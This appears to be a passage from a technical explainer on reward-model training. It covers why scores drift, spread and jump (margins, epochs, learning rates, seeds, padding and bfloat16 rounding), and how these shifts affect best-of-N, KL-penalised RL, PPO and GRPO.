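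Disagreement in the preference labels limits only how far apart the scores for the same prompt spread. All the scores for one prompt can still shift together, by a different amount than those for another prompt, which can widen the histogram of all scores even when the gaps between responses to the same prompt don't grow.

### Why the held-out loss can rise while accuracy stays the same

Pairs held out of training show when the margins have grown too large. Suppose a model ranks 75 per cent of these pairs correctly, and its margins are all the same size, positive for the pairs it ranks correctly and negative for the others. Multiplying every score by the same positive number changes the size of the margins but not the rankings.

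| Size of every margin | Loss on correctly ranked pairs | Loss on wrongly ranked pairs | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.97 | 0.60 | 75% |
| 1 | 0.31 | 1.31 | 0.56 | 75% |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3.05 | 0.80 | 75% |
| 10 | 0.00005 | 10.0 | 2.50 | 75% |

Tripling every score from the second row to the third raises the average loss from 0.56 to 0.80. This is worse than the 0.69 from giving every response the same score, even though the model still ranks three pairs in four correctly. The loss on the correctly ranked pairs is already near zero and can't fall below it, while the loss on a wrongly ranked pair rises by almost one for every extra point of margin. Multiplying the margins of 3 by 0.37 (the calibration slope) would reduce them to 1.10, which gives the lowest average loss.

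Soudry and colleagues prove that in their setting the validation loss keeps rising at least as fast as log t if ŵ misclassifies even one validation example. They also trained a convolutional image classifier for 4,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Between epochs 50 and 4,000, the length of the last layer's weight vector rose from 13.6 to 27.5 and the validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18, while the share of validation images misclassified fell from 12.4 to 8.9 per cent.

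They advise using the validation error rate to decide when to stop training and ignoring the rising loss. That is reasonable for a classifier whose users need only the label, but a reward model's users may also need the size of the margins, which the error rate doesn't measure.

### One pass through the data or several

During the first epoch, the model computes its loss on each pair before learning from it, so every batch works like a small held-out test. Suppose the model ranks 75 per cent of new pairs correctly. If all margins have size 3, the average slope of the loss with respect to that size is 0.25 × 0.95 − 0.75 × 0.05, or about +0.20, so training shrinks the margins. When the margins are near zero, the slope is about −0.25, so training widens them. Much of the widening in a first epoch is therefore ordinary learning, as the margins grow from almost nothing to the size that matches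 the model's accuracy.

A second epoch shifts this balance because the model has already trained on the same pairs, including the odd ones. If it now ranks 95 per cent of them correctly, widening the margins keeps lowering the training loss until they reach log 19, or 2.94. On new pairs the model may still be right only 75 per cent of the time, for which the best margin is log 3, or 1.10.

This fits what OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the InstructGPT paper, which describes a reward model trained for a single epoch. Changing the learning rate by up to 50 per cent made little difference, but training for several epochs quickly overfitted the data and clearly worsened the validation loss. Zhu and colleagues started from that observation and attributed the problem to rarely compared options, as in their three-option example. To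 fix it, they moved the labels towards the model's own predicted probabilities after every epoch. Replacing a label of 1 with 0.9 makes the best margin finite again, at 2.20.

Many developers still stop after one epoch. *RLBFF* (2025) trained all its reward models with a single numerical output for one epoch, citing the risk of overfitting, but trained its generative judges for three. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) also lists one epoch for every model size. But *RewardBench 2* (2025) trained its own reward models and found that more than one epoch can improve results. *A Long Way to Go* (2023) had already reported in passing that accuracy on held-out pairs didn't fall significantly even after five epochs.

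InstructGPT's warning is about validation loss, while the two more favourable results are about accuracy, so the findings conflict less than they seem to. Suppose a second epoch raises held-out accuracy from 75 to 76 per cent and the margins from 1 to 3. The loss also rises, from 0.56 to 0.77, so a developer would stop after the first epoch if they were watching the loss but continue if they were watching accuracy.

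RewardBench 2 could not have detected such a change, because multiplying all scores by ten would not affect its results. In five of its six domains, a reward model earns credit for scoring the one correct response above the three incorrect ones. The sixth domain contains questions with several correct answers, such as naming a colour of the rainbow. There the benchmark also checks whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers exceeds the gap between the best- and worst-scored correct ones. Its results are good evidence that longer training can improve rankings, but they can't show whether the margins remain a sensible size.

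### Where the growth sits in the network

A score is the product of the score head's weights and the hidden state, so wider margins could come from either. Hong and colleagues measured both in four models of between one and three billion parameters, each trained with four random seeds. The length (or norm) of the head's weight vector started near 1 and stayed between about 0.98 and 1.005, while the distance between the chosen and rejected hidden states grew throughout the epoch.

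The loss directly pushes the two hidden states apart. Its gradient with respect to the chosen hidden state is −σ(−m) times the head's weights, and the gradient for the rejected one is the exact opposite. Each update therefore tends to move the two states in opposite directions along the head's weight vector, which widens the margin. Hong and colleagues saw the distribution of distances become more skewed as it widened. This means that some pairs moved apart disproportionately, because uniform stretching would not have changed the skewness.

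They explain the head's nearly constant length by its small gradient, whose length is σ(−m) times the distance between the hidden states. That distance is small early in training, and σ(−m) is small later. The low learning rate is a simpler explanation. They trained on 51,200 pairs in batches of 128, which makes 400 steps, and the learning rate for the three-billion-parameter models peaked at 0.000003 before declining to zero. If they used Adam, each weight could have moved by only about 0.0006 over the run. The head's weights have a typical size of about 0.02, so its length could hardly have changed by more than 3 per cent. The same limit applies to each weight in the lower layers, but there are billions of them and their small changes add up.

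The head may also have contributed by turning, even if its length stayed constant. If each of about 2,000 weights moves by 0.0006, the head can turn by about 1.5 degrees with almost no change in length. For two hidden states that are 30 apart, which is within the range Hong and colleagues plotted, this could change the margin by up to 0.8. Most of the growth probably does come from the hidden states, but the split could be different in a run with a higher learning rate for the head.

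Hong and colleagues also computed the effective rank of the hidden states, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which they vary. Ten equally strong directions give an effective rank of 10. If one becomes ten times as strong as the others, the effective rank drops to 5.7. They found that the released reward model Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2 had an effective rank of 23.34 on its training data and 33.76 on the pairs of RM-Bench, a separate test. They read the gap as a sign of overfitting. A model they trained with a penalty on the sum of the scores had nearly equal ranks of 33.45 and 33.59.

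If training stretched those hidden states along a few directions that separate chosen from rejected responses, that would explain the low rank on the training data. But the comparison covers only two models, trained by different teams, so they may also differ in ways other than the penalty. The effective rank also depends on how varied the texts are. Measuring it on new pairs from the same source as the training data would show how much of the gap comes from memorisation.

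### Does the spread itself cause overfitting?

Hong and colleagues attribute over-optimisation, by which they mean overfitting of the reward model, mainly to excessive dispersion of hidden-state norms. Their evidence shows that the two can occur together, but it doesn't establish that one causes the other.

In their main experiments, the researchers used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, instead of human annotators to label which of two responses to each prompt was better. They then tested whether the new reward models agreed with ArmoRM on other prompts and on responses from unfamiliar language models. This gave them an exact standard to test against, but it also removed the disagreement that limits margins. ArmoRM would label the same pair the same way every time, so p is 1 for the response it favours and no finite margin is best, however much data they collect. The scores might spread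 less with human labels. The researchers also trained on an existing set of high-quality synthetic preferences, but there they had no true preference model to compare with.

The hidden states' measured norms, or lengths, also seem too uniform to account for much of the spread in scores. In Hong and colleagues' charts, they range from about 174 to 186 for the larger Qwen model and from about 91 to 93 for the larger Llama model. If those ranges cover most responses, going from the shortest to the longest hidden state at a fixed angle to the head would raise a Qwen score of 3.0 only to 3.2, so the angle must account for most of the variation. The paper's hypothesis concerns variation in length, but the growth it tracks during training is in the distance between paired states, which can increase without any change in length. For example, two hidden states of length 180 are 30 apart if they point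 about ten degrees away from each other.

A more direct test compared three alternative losses. A hinge loss stops rewarding a margin once it reaches a set size. A normalised loss divides the margin by the combined size of the two scores, so inflating both no longer lowers the loss. A boosted loss adds terms that separately push chosen scores up and rejected scores down. If excessive growth is the problem, the first two should help and the third should hurt. The table shows how well the resulting models agreed with ArmoRM's rankings on new prompts and unfamiliar responses, measured by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones.

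| Language model | Pairwise loss | Hinge loss | Normalised loss | Boosted loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 1B | 0.507 | 0.513 | 0.449 | 0.494 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.557 | 0.556 | 0.451 | 0.520 |
| Llama-3.2 3B | 0.609 | 0.610 | 0.551 | 0.585 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.587 | 0.569 | 0.528 | 0.556 |

The hinge loss helped slightly with the Llama models and hurt with the Qwen models. The normalised loss was worse every time, which Hong and colleagues take as a sign that the length of the hidden state contains useful information. Only the boosted loss behaved as predicted, but its models were also 0.5 to 1 percentage points less accurate on new responses to the training prompts. Overfitting in the paper's sense would have raised this accuracy, so the boosted models appear to be worse overall.

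The boosted loss also fixes the level of the scores as well as changing their spread, because its extra terms push every chosen response's score above zero and every rejected one's below, whatever the prompt. Either change could account for the lower accuracy. Hong and colleagues expected this loss to increase the dispersion of the norms, but they charted the norms only for models trained with the plain loss and with their penalty. Measuring the dispersion under all the losses would show whether it predicts accuracy.

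Spread alone can't reduce accuracy, because multiplying all scores by the same positive number never reverses a ranking. It could still do harm by affecting later training. Once most margins are wide, a few badly ranked pairs dominate the gradient, and the model can perhaps fit them only by memorising them. Memorisation would then both widen the spread and reduce accuracy on new pairs, even if neither change caused the other.

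### Margin terms and two humps

Some training recipes widen the scores deliberately. They subtract a positive number k, called a margin term, from the margin inside the loss:

loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected − k)

If the loss subtracts k from the margin between the two scores, the chosen response must lead by k before the loss on the pair falls to 0.69. A developer can set a larger k for pairs with a strong preference and a smaller one for close calls, using strength ratings that most preference datasets omit. If three in four annotators prefer one response and k is 3 whichever response they choose, the margin that minimises the loss rises from 1.10 to 3.70. The sigmoid of 3.70 is 0.98, so the margin no longer matches the 75 per cent of annotators who prefer that response.

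A margin term can also give the histogram of scores two peaks. Suppose there are equally many chosen and rejected scores, and each group follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The combined histogram has a single peak as long as the two averages are no more than 2 apart. Adding the term raises the best margin from 1.10 to 3.70, so the histogram goes from one peak to two even though the annotators' preferences are the same. The boosted loss favours a similar split, with the chosen responses above zero and the rejected ones below.

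## What makes scores jump between steps, runs and evaluations?

The average score in a training log can jump by half a point between two steps even if the reward model hasn't changed, because each batch contains different prompts. A jump is worth investigating only if it is larger than chance would produce.

### How far a batch average moves by chance

Suppose scores differ between prompts with a standard deviation of 3. The mean over a batch of 64 randomly chosen prompts then has a standard error of 3 / √64 = 0.375, which is its typical distance from the mean over all prompts. About one batch mean in twenty is more than 0.75 from that overall mean. The difference between two successive batch means has a standard deviation of 0.53, so roughly one step in six changes the logged mean by more than 0.75.

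The standard error of the mean score depends on the number of different prompts. If scores have a standard deviation of 3 between prompts, and the 64 pairs come from long rankings of responses to only eight prompts, the standard error is 1.06. Small batches have the same problem. *A Long Way to Go* combined two batches of two prompts for each update. With the same standard deviation, the mean over those four prompts would have a standard error of 1.5.

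These chance swings are easy to mistake for drift. The chosen and rejected means cover the same prompts, so a batch of prompts with high offsets raises both. The margin is usually steadier because the offsets cancel. Accuracy is also noisy. A model that ranks 75 per cent of pairs correctly will typically score from 64 to 86 per cent on batches of 64 pairs.

The highest and lowest scores in a batch vary more from batch to batch than the mean does, because each depends on a single response. If 64 scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, the highest is on average about 7 points above the mean. It varies between batches by about 1.4 points, nearly four times as much as the mean does. Long tails in the distribution make the extremes vary even more.

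*The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (Huang, Noukhovitch and colleagues, 2024) shows the same pattern in a real run. It reproduced an early OpenAI project that trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. The reward models' loss and accuracy looked stable during training, while the chosen responses' scores fluctuated. With batches of 64 and a standard deviation of 1.9 in the largest model's validation scores, sampling alone would move the mean chosen score by up to about half a point either way. The curve can't show how much of the fluctuation came from the model, because every point covers different summaries.

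Evaluations can also differ because their data differ. Huang and colleagues measured accuracy separately on each numbered batch of the annotators' work in that project. Their smallest reward model, with one billion parameters, ranked 50.8 per cent of the pairs in batch 11 correctly and 77.1 per cent of those in batch 13. If a developer evaluated one checkpoint on batch 11 and the next on batch 13, accuracy would appear to rise by 26 points even if the model had not changed.

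### Learning rate and warm-up

If the scores of a fixed reference set change suddenly and the scoring code is working properly, the reward model's weights must have changed abruptly. Sampling noise can't explain the change, because the responses are the same each time.

The simplest reason for a jump is a high learning rate. The one-step formula for the change in scores holds only for small steps. Doubling the learning rate doubles the predicted change but roughly quadruples the leading error in the prediction. With a large enough step, the margin can shrink when it should have grown, and the loss goes up. The score level can jump at much smaller steps, because the pairwise loss stays the same when both scores rise or fall equally.

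The first steps are particularly risky with Adam, because there are no earlier gradients to average. At step one, nearly every weight moves by the full learning rate, even if its gradient is mostly noise. Later, Adam averages gradients over several batches and much of the noise cancels, so a weight whose gradient is pure noise typically moves by about a quarter of the learning rate per step.

Warm-up avoids this problem by raising the learning rate gradually from near zero. Eisenstein and colleagues used 500 warm-up steps for their dialogue reward models and 1,000 for their summarisation models, so the first step was a small fraction of its full size. Hugging Face's reward trainer had no warm-up by default in April 2025, although it limited the size of the gradient.

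The published learning rates in the table differ by a factor of 100. One of the sources, *Scaling Reward Modeling without Human Supervision* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026), trained reward models to recognise the true continuation of a web page instead of using human preferences. It tried five learning rates and found the same one worked best for every language model tested.

| Source | Learning rate | Warm-up |
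|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 0.000001 | First 5 per cent of training |
| Huang and colleagues | 0.000003 | Not listed |
| Hugging Face, default in April 2025 | 0.00005 | None |
| Eisenstein and colleagues, preference tasks | 0.0001 | 500 or 1,000 steps |

These rates aren't directly comparable, because the language models, batch sizes and optimisers differ. But a developer who applies a library's default to a different model could easily use a rate many times too high.

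Larger reward models may train less stably. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* reports that OpenAI's reward models with 6 billion parameters trained stably across a wide range of learning rates, while those with 175 billion were more unstable. That was one reason OpenAI used the smaller size. The paper is describing instability in training generally, so this isn't evidence that the scores jumped while the loss stayed smooth.

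### When one pair dominates a batch

A few badly ranked pairs can also cause a jump, because the factor σ(−m) gives them the most weight. Suppose 63 pairs in a batch have a margin of 4 and one has a margin of −4, perhaps because an annotator clicked the wrong button. The factor is 0.018 for each of the 63 pairs, or 1.13 in total, and 0.98 for the other pair, which therefore accounts for 46 per cent of the sum.

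The mislabelled pair's share of the gradient can be larger still if its two responses have very different hidden states. In *When Distance Distracts*, Xie, Bai and colleagues (2025) grouped pairs with nearly equal margins and found that within each group, the gradient was longer for pairs whose hidden states were further apart. For the weights of the score head, the length is exactly σ(−m) times that distance. For the rest of the network, the distance gives only an upper limit, which depends on an assumption about how smoothly the hidden states change with the weights. If the mislabelled pair's hidden states are three times as far apart as those of the other pairs, its share in the example rises from 46 to 72 per cent.

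A mislabelled pair has a limited effect, since σ(−m) never exceeds 1, and Adam limits it further. If the gradient on some weight has been steady at 1 and jumps to 10 for one step, Adam's step grows only about 1.8-fold with the usual settings, because the spike enters both the average gradient and the size that Adam divides by. With the faster-adapting settings that Fan and colleagues used, the step shrinks to about 0.8 of its previous size. The average gradient also retains part of the spike for ten or more steps, so a bad pair is more likely to cause a gradual decline over a dozen steps than a sudden drop at one.

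Gradient clipping, another common safeguard, scales down a batch's gradient when its norm exceeds a set limit. This works well against a rare spike, but it also shrinks the contribution of the good pairs in that batch. If nearly every batch exceeds the limit, clipping helps much less, because Adam largely undoes a rescaling that affects all steps alike.

Fan and colleagues found that benchmark accuracy rose more steadily when they used batches of 32 prompts instead of 8, and when the web text came from a cleaner source. Both results fit the idea that isolated bad pairs disturb training. But their method compares each prompt's true continuation with the continuations of all the other prompts in the batch, so a batch of 8 gives 56 comparisons and a batch of 32 gives 992. The extra comparisons may have helped in other ways, and the curves show accuracy rather than scores.

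### The order of the data

The order of the training data affects the model as well as the logged averages. If the file puts all safety prompts first and all reasoning prompts second, the shared weights move in the direction that suits safety prompts for hundreds of steps, and then the direction changes. The size of the steps may change too. Xie and colleagues compared the categories of RewardBench, a public test for reward models, and found that reasoning pairs had the smallest gradients on average. The two responses in a reasoning pair often differ only in one mistake, so their hidden states are close together. In a typical safety pair, one response refuses a request and the other complies, so their hidden states are far apart.

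Shuffling the whole dataset before training mixes the sources and prevents such switches. Some training options partly undo the shuffling. For example, Hugging Face's trainer can group responses of similar length to save computation. If the reward model favours long answers, this grouping makes the average score vary more from batch to batch than the formula for random batches predicts.

Training metrics can jump at the start of a new epoch without any abrupt change in the model, because the training pairs switch from new ones to ones it has already seen. If the model has memorised some of them, the training loss drops at once and the logged margin rises sharply, while the loss on held-out pairs continues smoothly. No published example for a reward model seems to exist, but the effect follows whenever a model remembers individual pairs.

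Restarting an interrupted run can cause a real jump in scores when the checkpoint contains only the model's weights. Without Adam's record of recent gradients, the first steps after the restart are as large and noisy as those at the beginning of training. Repeating the warm-up makes a jump less likely.

### Why two runs give different scores

Reward models differ between runs before training starts, because the score head begins with random weights. Hong and colleagues drew each weight from a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of entries in the hidden state. If H is 2,048, the standard deviation of a weight is 0.022.

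Huang and colleagues write this rule with 1/√(H + 1), while Hong and colleagues use 1/(H + 1), which Huang and colleagues describe as a typo in OpenAI's original paper. The two expressions agree if the first is a standard deviation and the second a variance. A developer who mistook 1/√(H + 1) for the variance would start with weights, and therefore scores, nearly seven times too large.

Even with the correct rule, scores start at a different level in each run. A response with hidden state h starts with a random score whose standard deviation is |h| / √(H + 1), where |h| is the length of h. In the larger Qwen model of Hong and colleagues, hidden states had a length of about 180 after training. If they were about as long at the start, the standard deviation would be about 4. Hong and colleagues also note that hidden states in language models cluster in a few regions, so a random head tends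 to give all responses similar scores. Most scores might start near 3 with one seed and near −5 with another.

The pairwise loss doesn't reduce the differences between these levels, and results from Huang and colleagues suggest that large differences remain after training. They trained reward models of three sizes with four random seeds each. The table gives the mean ± standard deviation across seeds.

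| Parameters | Average score | Standard deviation of the scores | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 2.1 ± 0.9 | 1.66 ± 0.09 | 62.8% ± 0.2 |
| 2.8 billion | 0.9 ± 2.4 | 1.36 ± 0.21 | 66.9% ± 0.3 |
| 6.9 billion | 4.8 ± 1.5 | 1.91 ± 0.08 | 68.9% ± 0.4 |

The average score varied by 1 to 2.5 points between seeds, while accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point. The spread of the scores was also fairly consistent between seeds, as expected if preferences determine the margins between scores but not their overall level. But there were only four seeds, and we can't tell from the final scores how much of the difference existed at the start and how much came from drift. Huang and colleagues also shift each finished model's scores so that human-written summaries average zero. The averages in the table are probably from before that shift, since the summaries in the validation pairs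 are unlikely to have scored almost 5 points above the human-written ones.

A seed usually controls both the head's initial weights and the order of the data. *Fine-Tuning Pretrained Language Models* (2020) separated their effects by training text classifiers with every combination of several weight initializations and several data orders. On all four tasks, both contributed similar amounts to the variation in performance. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment for reward-model scores.

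Random heads also affect benchmark results before any training. Fan and colleagues attached five different random heads to an untrained reward model with about three billion parameters and tested it on RewardBench 2. The mean accuracy was about 0.26, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.223 to 0.297. This is little better than guessing, which would give about 0.25 in most of the benchmark's domains. The interval still matters for judging progress because it extends 3.7 percentage points either side of the mean, nearly half of the 7.7 points they report as their best average gain from training. They therefore compared each trained model with its own starting point.

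Seeds can also change which responses a reward model prefers, which an offset can't explain because it shifts every score equally. Eisenstein and colleagues built their 25 reward models for each task and size by training five copies of a language model from scratch and fine-tuning each copy five times. The models with three billion parameters all had an accuracy close to 71.4 per cent on held-out summary pairs. But when they picked the best of 16 new summaries written by another language model, two models fine-tuned from the same copy agreed only 57 per cent of the time, and two from different copies agreed 40 per cent of the time. Two random picks would agree 6 per cent of the time.

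The reward models agreed even less as Eisenstein and colleagues trained a policy against one of them, especially when the policy was allowed to move far from its starting point. The preference pairs only constrain scores for responses like those in the dataset. Further away, the models extrapolate differently, and you can't detect the difference by measuring accuracy on familiar pairs.

### When the same checkpoint gives different scores

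If the weights, prompt and response are all unchanged, a large difference in the score probably comes from the scoring code. One possible cause is dropout, which randomly sets some of the network's internal values to zero during training and scales up the rest. If dropout affects only the last hidden state, which has 2,048 entries and a norm of 180 in the example above, dropping 5 per cent of the entries would change each score by about 0.9. The scores of the two responses in a pair would normally change by different amounts.

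Developers usually turn dropout off when they use a finished model, but it's easy to forget to do so. Huang and colleagues also disabled it during reward-model training, and Hugging Face's trainer does so by default. However, the documentation's example for LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights, includes a separate dropout rate of 10 per cent. The documentation doesn't explain which setting takes precedence.

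Another fault is reading the score at the wrong token. To process several texts together, the software pads the shorter ones with filler tokens to the same length. The score should come from the last real token, normally a marker that ends the response. Huang and colleagues printed the score head's output at every token of one summary. It was 0.65 at the end marker, 0.24 one token earlier, −1.83 two tokens earlier and −3.93 three tokens earlier. Only the value at the end marker is meaningful, because training adjusts only that one.

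Some code finds the last token of a response by looking for the first padding token and stepping back by one. Many developers use the same token for padding and for the end marker, in which case the code stops at the real end marker and reads the score one token too early. Other code always reads the final position in the batch, which is a padding token for every text except the longest. The score of a response then depends on which other responses are in the batch.

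Truncation causes a similar problem. If the software cuts a long response at a length limit, the end marker is lost and the score is taken mid-sentence. This affects only the longest responses, so it may look as if the model has suddenly started scoring long answers lower. Huang and colleagues call the score of a response without an end marker undefined, and suggest replacing it with −1 when training a policy. Hugging Face's trainer drops pairs that exceed its limit (1,024 tokens by default in April 2025) rather than truncating them, which avoids the problem but changes which pairs the averages cover.

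Padding on the left instead of the right is harmless if the software makes the model ignore the padding. For Huang and colleagues' 6.9-billion-parameter model, switching sides changed the average score by about 0.0005. A much larger difference would suggest that the model is processing the padding as text.

Chat templates are a less visible source of error. A template surrounds each message with markers that show whether the user or the assistant wrote it. Hugging Face's trainer adds these markers automatically when the data are conversations. If a developer then scores plain text without the markers, or uses another model's template, the reward model receives input in a format it wasn't trained on. The final token may also differ, for example a line break instead of the end marker. Neither Hugging Face nor Huang and colleagues give a measured example, so the typical size of the error is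 unknown.

A checkpoint can also lack its score head, for instance because the developer saved only the language model. Some libraries then load the checkpoint with a new random head and print only a warning. Each load gives different scores, and accuracy falls to roughly chance.

### Rounding

Many training runs store numbers in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps between two and three significant digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers grows with their size. The table compares bfloat16 with float16, another 16-bit format, and the more precise float32.

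| Size of the score | Gap in bfloat16 | Gap in float16 | Gap in float32 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 2 | 0.008 | 0.001 | 0.0000001 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.03 | 0.004 | 0.0000005 |
| 16 to 32 | 0.125 | 0.016 | 0.000002 |
| 64 to 128 | 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.000008 |

Rounding scores to bfloat16 makes a prompt's offset matter, even though the offset cancels out of the pairwise loss in exact arithmetic. If two responses score 0.05 and 0.00 before an offset of 20 is added, their exact scores are 20.05 and 20.00. Bfloat16 rounds both to 20, so the margin becomes zero and the loss becomes 0.69. Rounding can also exaggerate a difference: scores of 20.05 and 20.07 become 20 and 20.125, which increases the margin from 0.02 to 0.125. As the score level drifts, the same pair may switch back and forth between a tie and a clear preference.

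The damage depends on where the rounding happens. Huang and colleagues trained with mixed precision, which keeps the weights in float32 but does most multiplications in bfloat16. If the score head also runs in bfloat16, the score is already rounded when it reaches the loss, and converting it to float32 afterwards can't restore the lost digits. Computing the head in float32 avoids this last rounding, although earlier layers still add small errors.

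Rounded scores are easy to recognise in a log. Between 16 and 32, every bfloat16 score is a multiple of 0.125, so 20.25 and 21.375 can occur but 20.3 can't. Huang and colleagues print summaries with scores such as −3.4151 and −6.7223, which aren't bfloat16 numbers, so the score head's output can't have been in that format. Even if it had been, the gaps between possible scores would have been at most about 0.03 at their average scores of 1 to 5. Rounding matters mainly when scores have drifted far from zero or when many pairs have close scores, and no published study appears to have measured its effect on a reward model.

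Rounding can also stop weights from changing. If a developer stores the weights themselves in bfloat16, the closest values to a typical score-head weight of 0.02 are about 0.0001 away. An update of 0.000003, the learning rate Huang and colleagues used, is so much smaller than that gap that it gets rounded away and the weight doesn't change. At a much higher learning rate, the weight would move in jumps of about 0.0001.

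## When does a shifting or widening score distribution do harm?

A reward model's scores can drift, spread and jump even when it ranks responses well. Whether that does harm depends on how developers use the scores. The table lists common uses and shows how each is affected by a prompt offset (the same amount added to every score for one prompt), a change of scale (every score multiplied by the same positive number) and a change in the ranking of the responses.

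| Use of the scores | Does a prompt offset matter? | Does a change of scale matter? | Does a change of order matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the best of N responses to one prompt | No | No | Only if the top response changes |
| Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, ideal result | No | Yes, like a change in the penalty | Yes |
| Policy-gradient training without a good baseline | Yes, it adds noise | Yes | Yes |
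| Training with scores normalised per prompt (GRPO) | No | Almost never | Yes |
| Weighting training examples by exp(score/β) | Yes, it reweights prompts | Yes | Yes |
| Discarding responses below a fixed score | Yes | Yes, unless the cutoff is zero | Only across the cutoff |
| Keeping the top 10 per cent across prompts | Yes | No | Only across the cutoff |
| Clipping scores to a fixed range | Yes | Yes | Yes, inside the range |
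| Adding the scores of several reward models | No, if the sum ranks responses to one prompt | Yes, if one model's scale changes | Yes |
| Taking the median or minimum of several models | Yes, if their offsets differ | Yes, if one model's scale changes | Yes |

### Picking the best response

Best-of-N sampling picks the highest-scoring of N responses to the same prompt, so adding 40 to every score or tripling them all doesn't change which response it picks. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a reward model that ranks every pair correctly is therefore always optimal for best-of-N, however close together its scores are.

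Scale doesn't affect how far best-of-N can move the policy either. That distance is usually measured by the KL divergence, which is the average log ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the old one, taken over responses from the new policy. Eisenstein and colleagues cite an upper limit for best-of-N of log N − (N − 1)/N, which depends only on N and is 1.84 for N = 16.

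### How scale changes the effect of a KL penalty

Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, so developers usually subtract a penalty. The policy is trained to maximise its average score minus β times its KL divergence from a frozen reference policy, normally the model it started from. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, restate the known solution to this problem:

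ideal policy(y | x) ∝ reference policy(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β)

Adding an offset C(x) to every score for a prompt multiplies each response's exponential by the same factor, exp(C(x)/β). The probabilities for a prompt must add up to one, so the factor cancels, and the score level can drift by any amount without changing the ideal policy.

Rescaling the scores changes the ideal policy. If the reference policy is equally likely to write two responses and one scores 1 point higher, the ideal policy at β = 1 favours the higher-scoring response by e^1, or 2.7 to 1. Doubling all scores raises the odds to e^2, or 7.4 to 1, the same as halving β. If these were the only possible responses, doubling the scores would raise the higher-scoring one's probability from 73 to 88 per cent and triple the KL divergence from the reference policy from 0.11 to 0.33.

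Xiao and colleagues point out that the objective is equivalent to maximising r/β with a penalty weight of 1, so only the ratio of the reward's scale to β matters. *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO* (2026) derives a matching result for direct preference optimisation, where the effective coefficient is the penalty weight divided by the scale of the annotators' noise. Clearer guidelines for annotators can therefore change the policy unexpectedly. In the earlier example, raising agreement from 75 to 90 per cent doubled the best margin, so with the same β, the new reward model would push the policy twice as hard.

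The effect is much larger at small values of β. At β = 0.1, one of the values Xiao and colleagues tested, a gap of 1 multiplies the odds by about 22,000 and a gap of 2 by about 490 million. Training normally stops long before the policy reaches such odds, but wider scores still push it further from the reference policy, where the reward model is less reliable. Some training setups partly compensate with a controller that adjusts β to keep the KL divergence near a target, as Tajwar, Singh and colleagues (2024) did in *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data*.

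The cancellation of offsets also assumes that the reward model scores whole responses. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (Kim, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows that this cancellation fails when rewards apply to individual reasoning steps, because the offset then depends on the text written so far. Suppose the training code adds up the step scores, and each score includes an unwanted offset of 1. The offsets add 10 points to a ten-step answer but only 5 to a five-step answer, so the policy learns to write longer answers.

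### Why offsets add noise to training

An offset in the scores doesn't change the ideal policy, but training has to find that policy from samples. A policy-gradient algorithm draws responses from the policy, scores them, and changes the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. A simple version multiplies each score by the gradient of the response's log-probability.

Suppose a policy has one weight and writes one of two responses with equal probability. Raising the weight makes the better response more likely. The slope is 0.5 for the better response and −0.5 for the worse one. The table shows the gradient estimate from a single sample.

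| Scores | Estimate from the better response | Estimate from the worse response | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 21 and 20 | 10.5 | −10 | 0.25 | 10.25 |
| 21 and 20, minus a baseline of 20.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

An offset of 20 leaves the average gradient unchanged but makes the estimate 41 times as noisy. Averaging away the extra noise would take about 1,700 times as many samples. Subtracting a baseline close to the prompt's average score removes the problem.

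PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard algorithm for RLHF, trains a second network to predict that baseline. This network has to learn every prompt's offset, even though the offsets contain no information about preferences. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization* that PPO can therefore produce different policies from two reward models that express identical preferences.

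PPO's limit on the size of each update can worsen the effect of a poor baseline. If a response scores above its baseline, PPO raises its probability, but only up to a set proportion, such as 20 per cent. When the baseline is 20 points too low, good and bad responses both score above it. PPO may then push both up to the same limit, which erases much of the difference between their updates.

Wu and colleagues propose drawing two responses per prompt and using only the difference between their scores, which cancels the offset exactly. Their algorithm scored higher than PPO at a given KL divergence, but it also differs from PPO in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of cancelling the offset. An online version of direct preference optimisation also cancels it. In the same experiments, that method could reach higher scores than PPO but gained less score per unit of KL divergence.

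GRPO (group relative policy optimisation) removes both the offset and the scale of the scores. It draws a group of responses to one prompt, subtracts the group's mean score and divides by its standard deviation. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 become 1, 0 and −1, as do scores of 30, 20 and 10. But so do scores of 3.02, 3.01 and 3.00, so GRPO can amplify differences that are only rounding errors.

Normalising over a whole batch, as Tajwar and colleagues describe, doesn't remove prompt offsets. In the earlier example, the responses to one prompt scored 5 and 4, and the responses to another scored −4 and −5. After normalisation, the worse response to the first prompt would score 0.77 and the better response to the second would score −0.77. Offsets also matter in reward-weighted regression, which trains the policy to imitate its own sampled responses, weighted by exp(score/β). At β = 1, an offset of 3 gives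 a prompt's responses 20 times as much weight, unless the code normalises the weights for each prompt.

### Thresholds, filters and clipping

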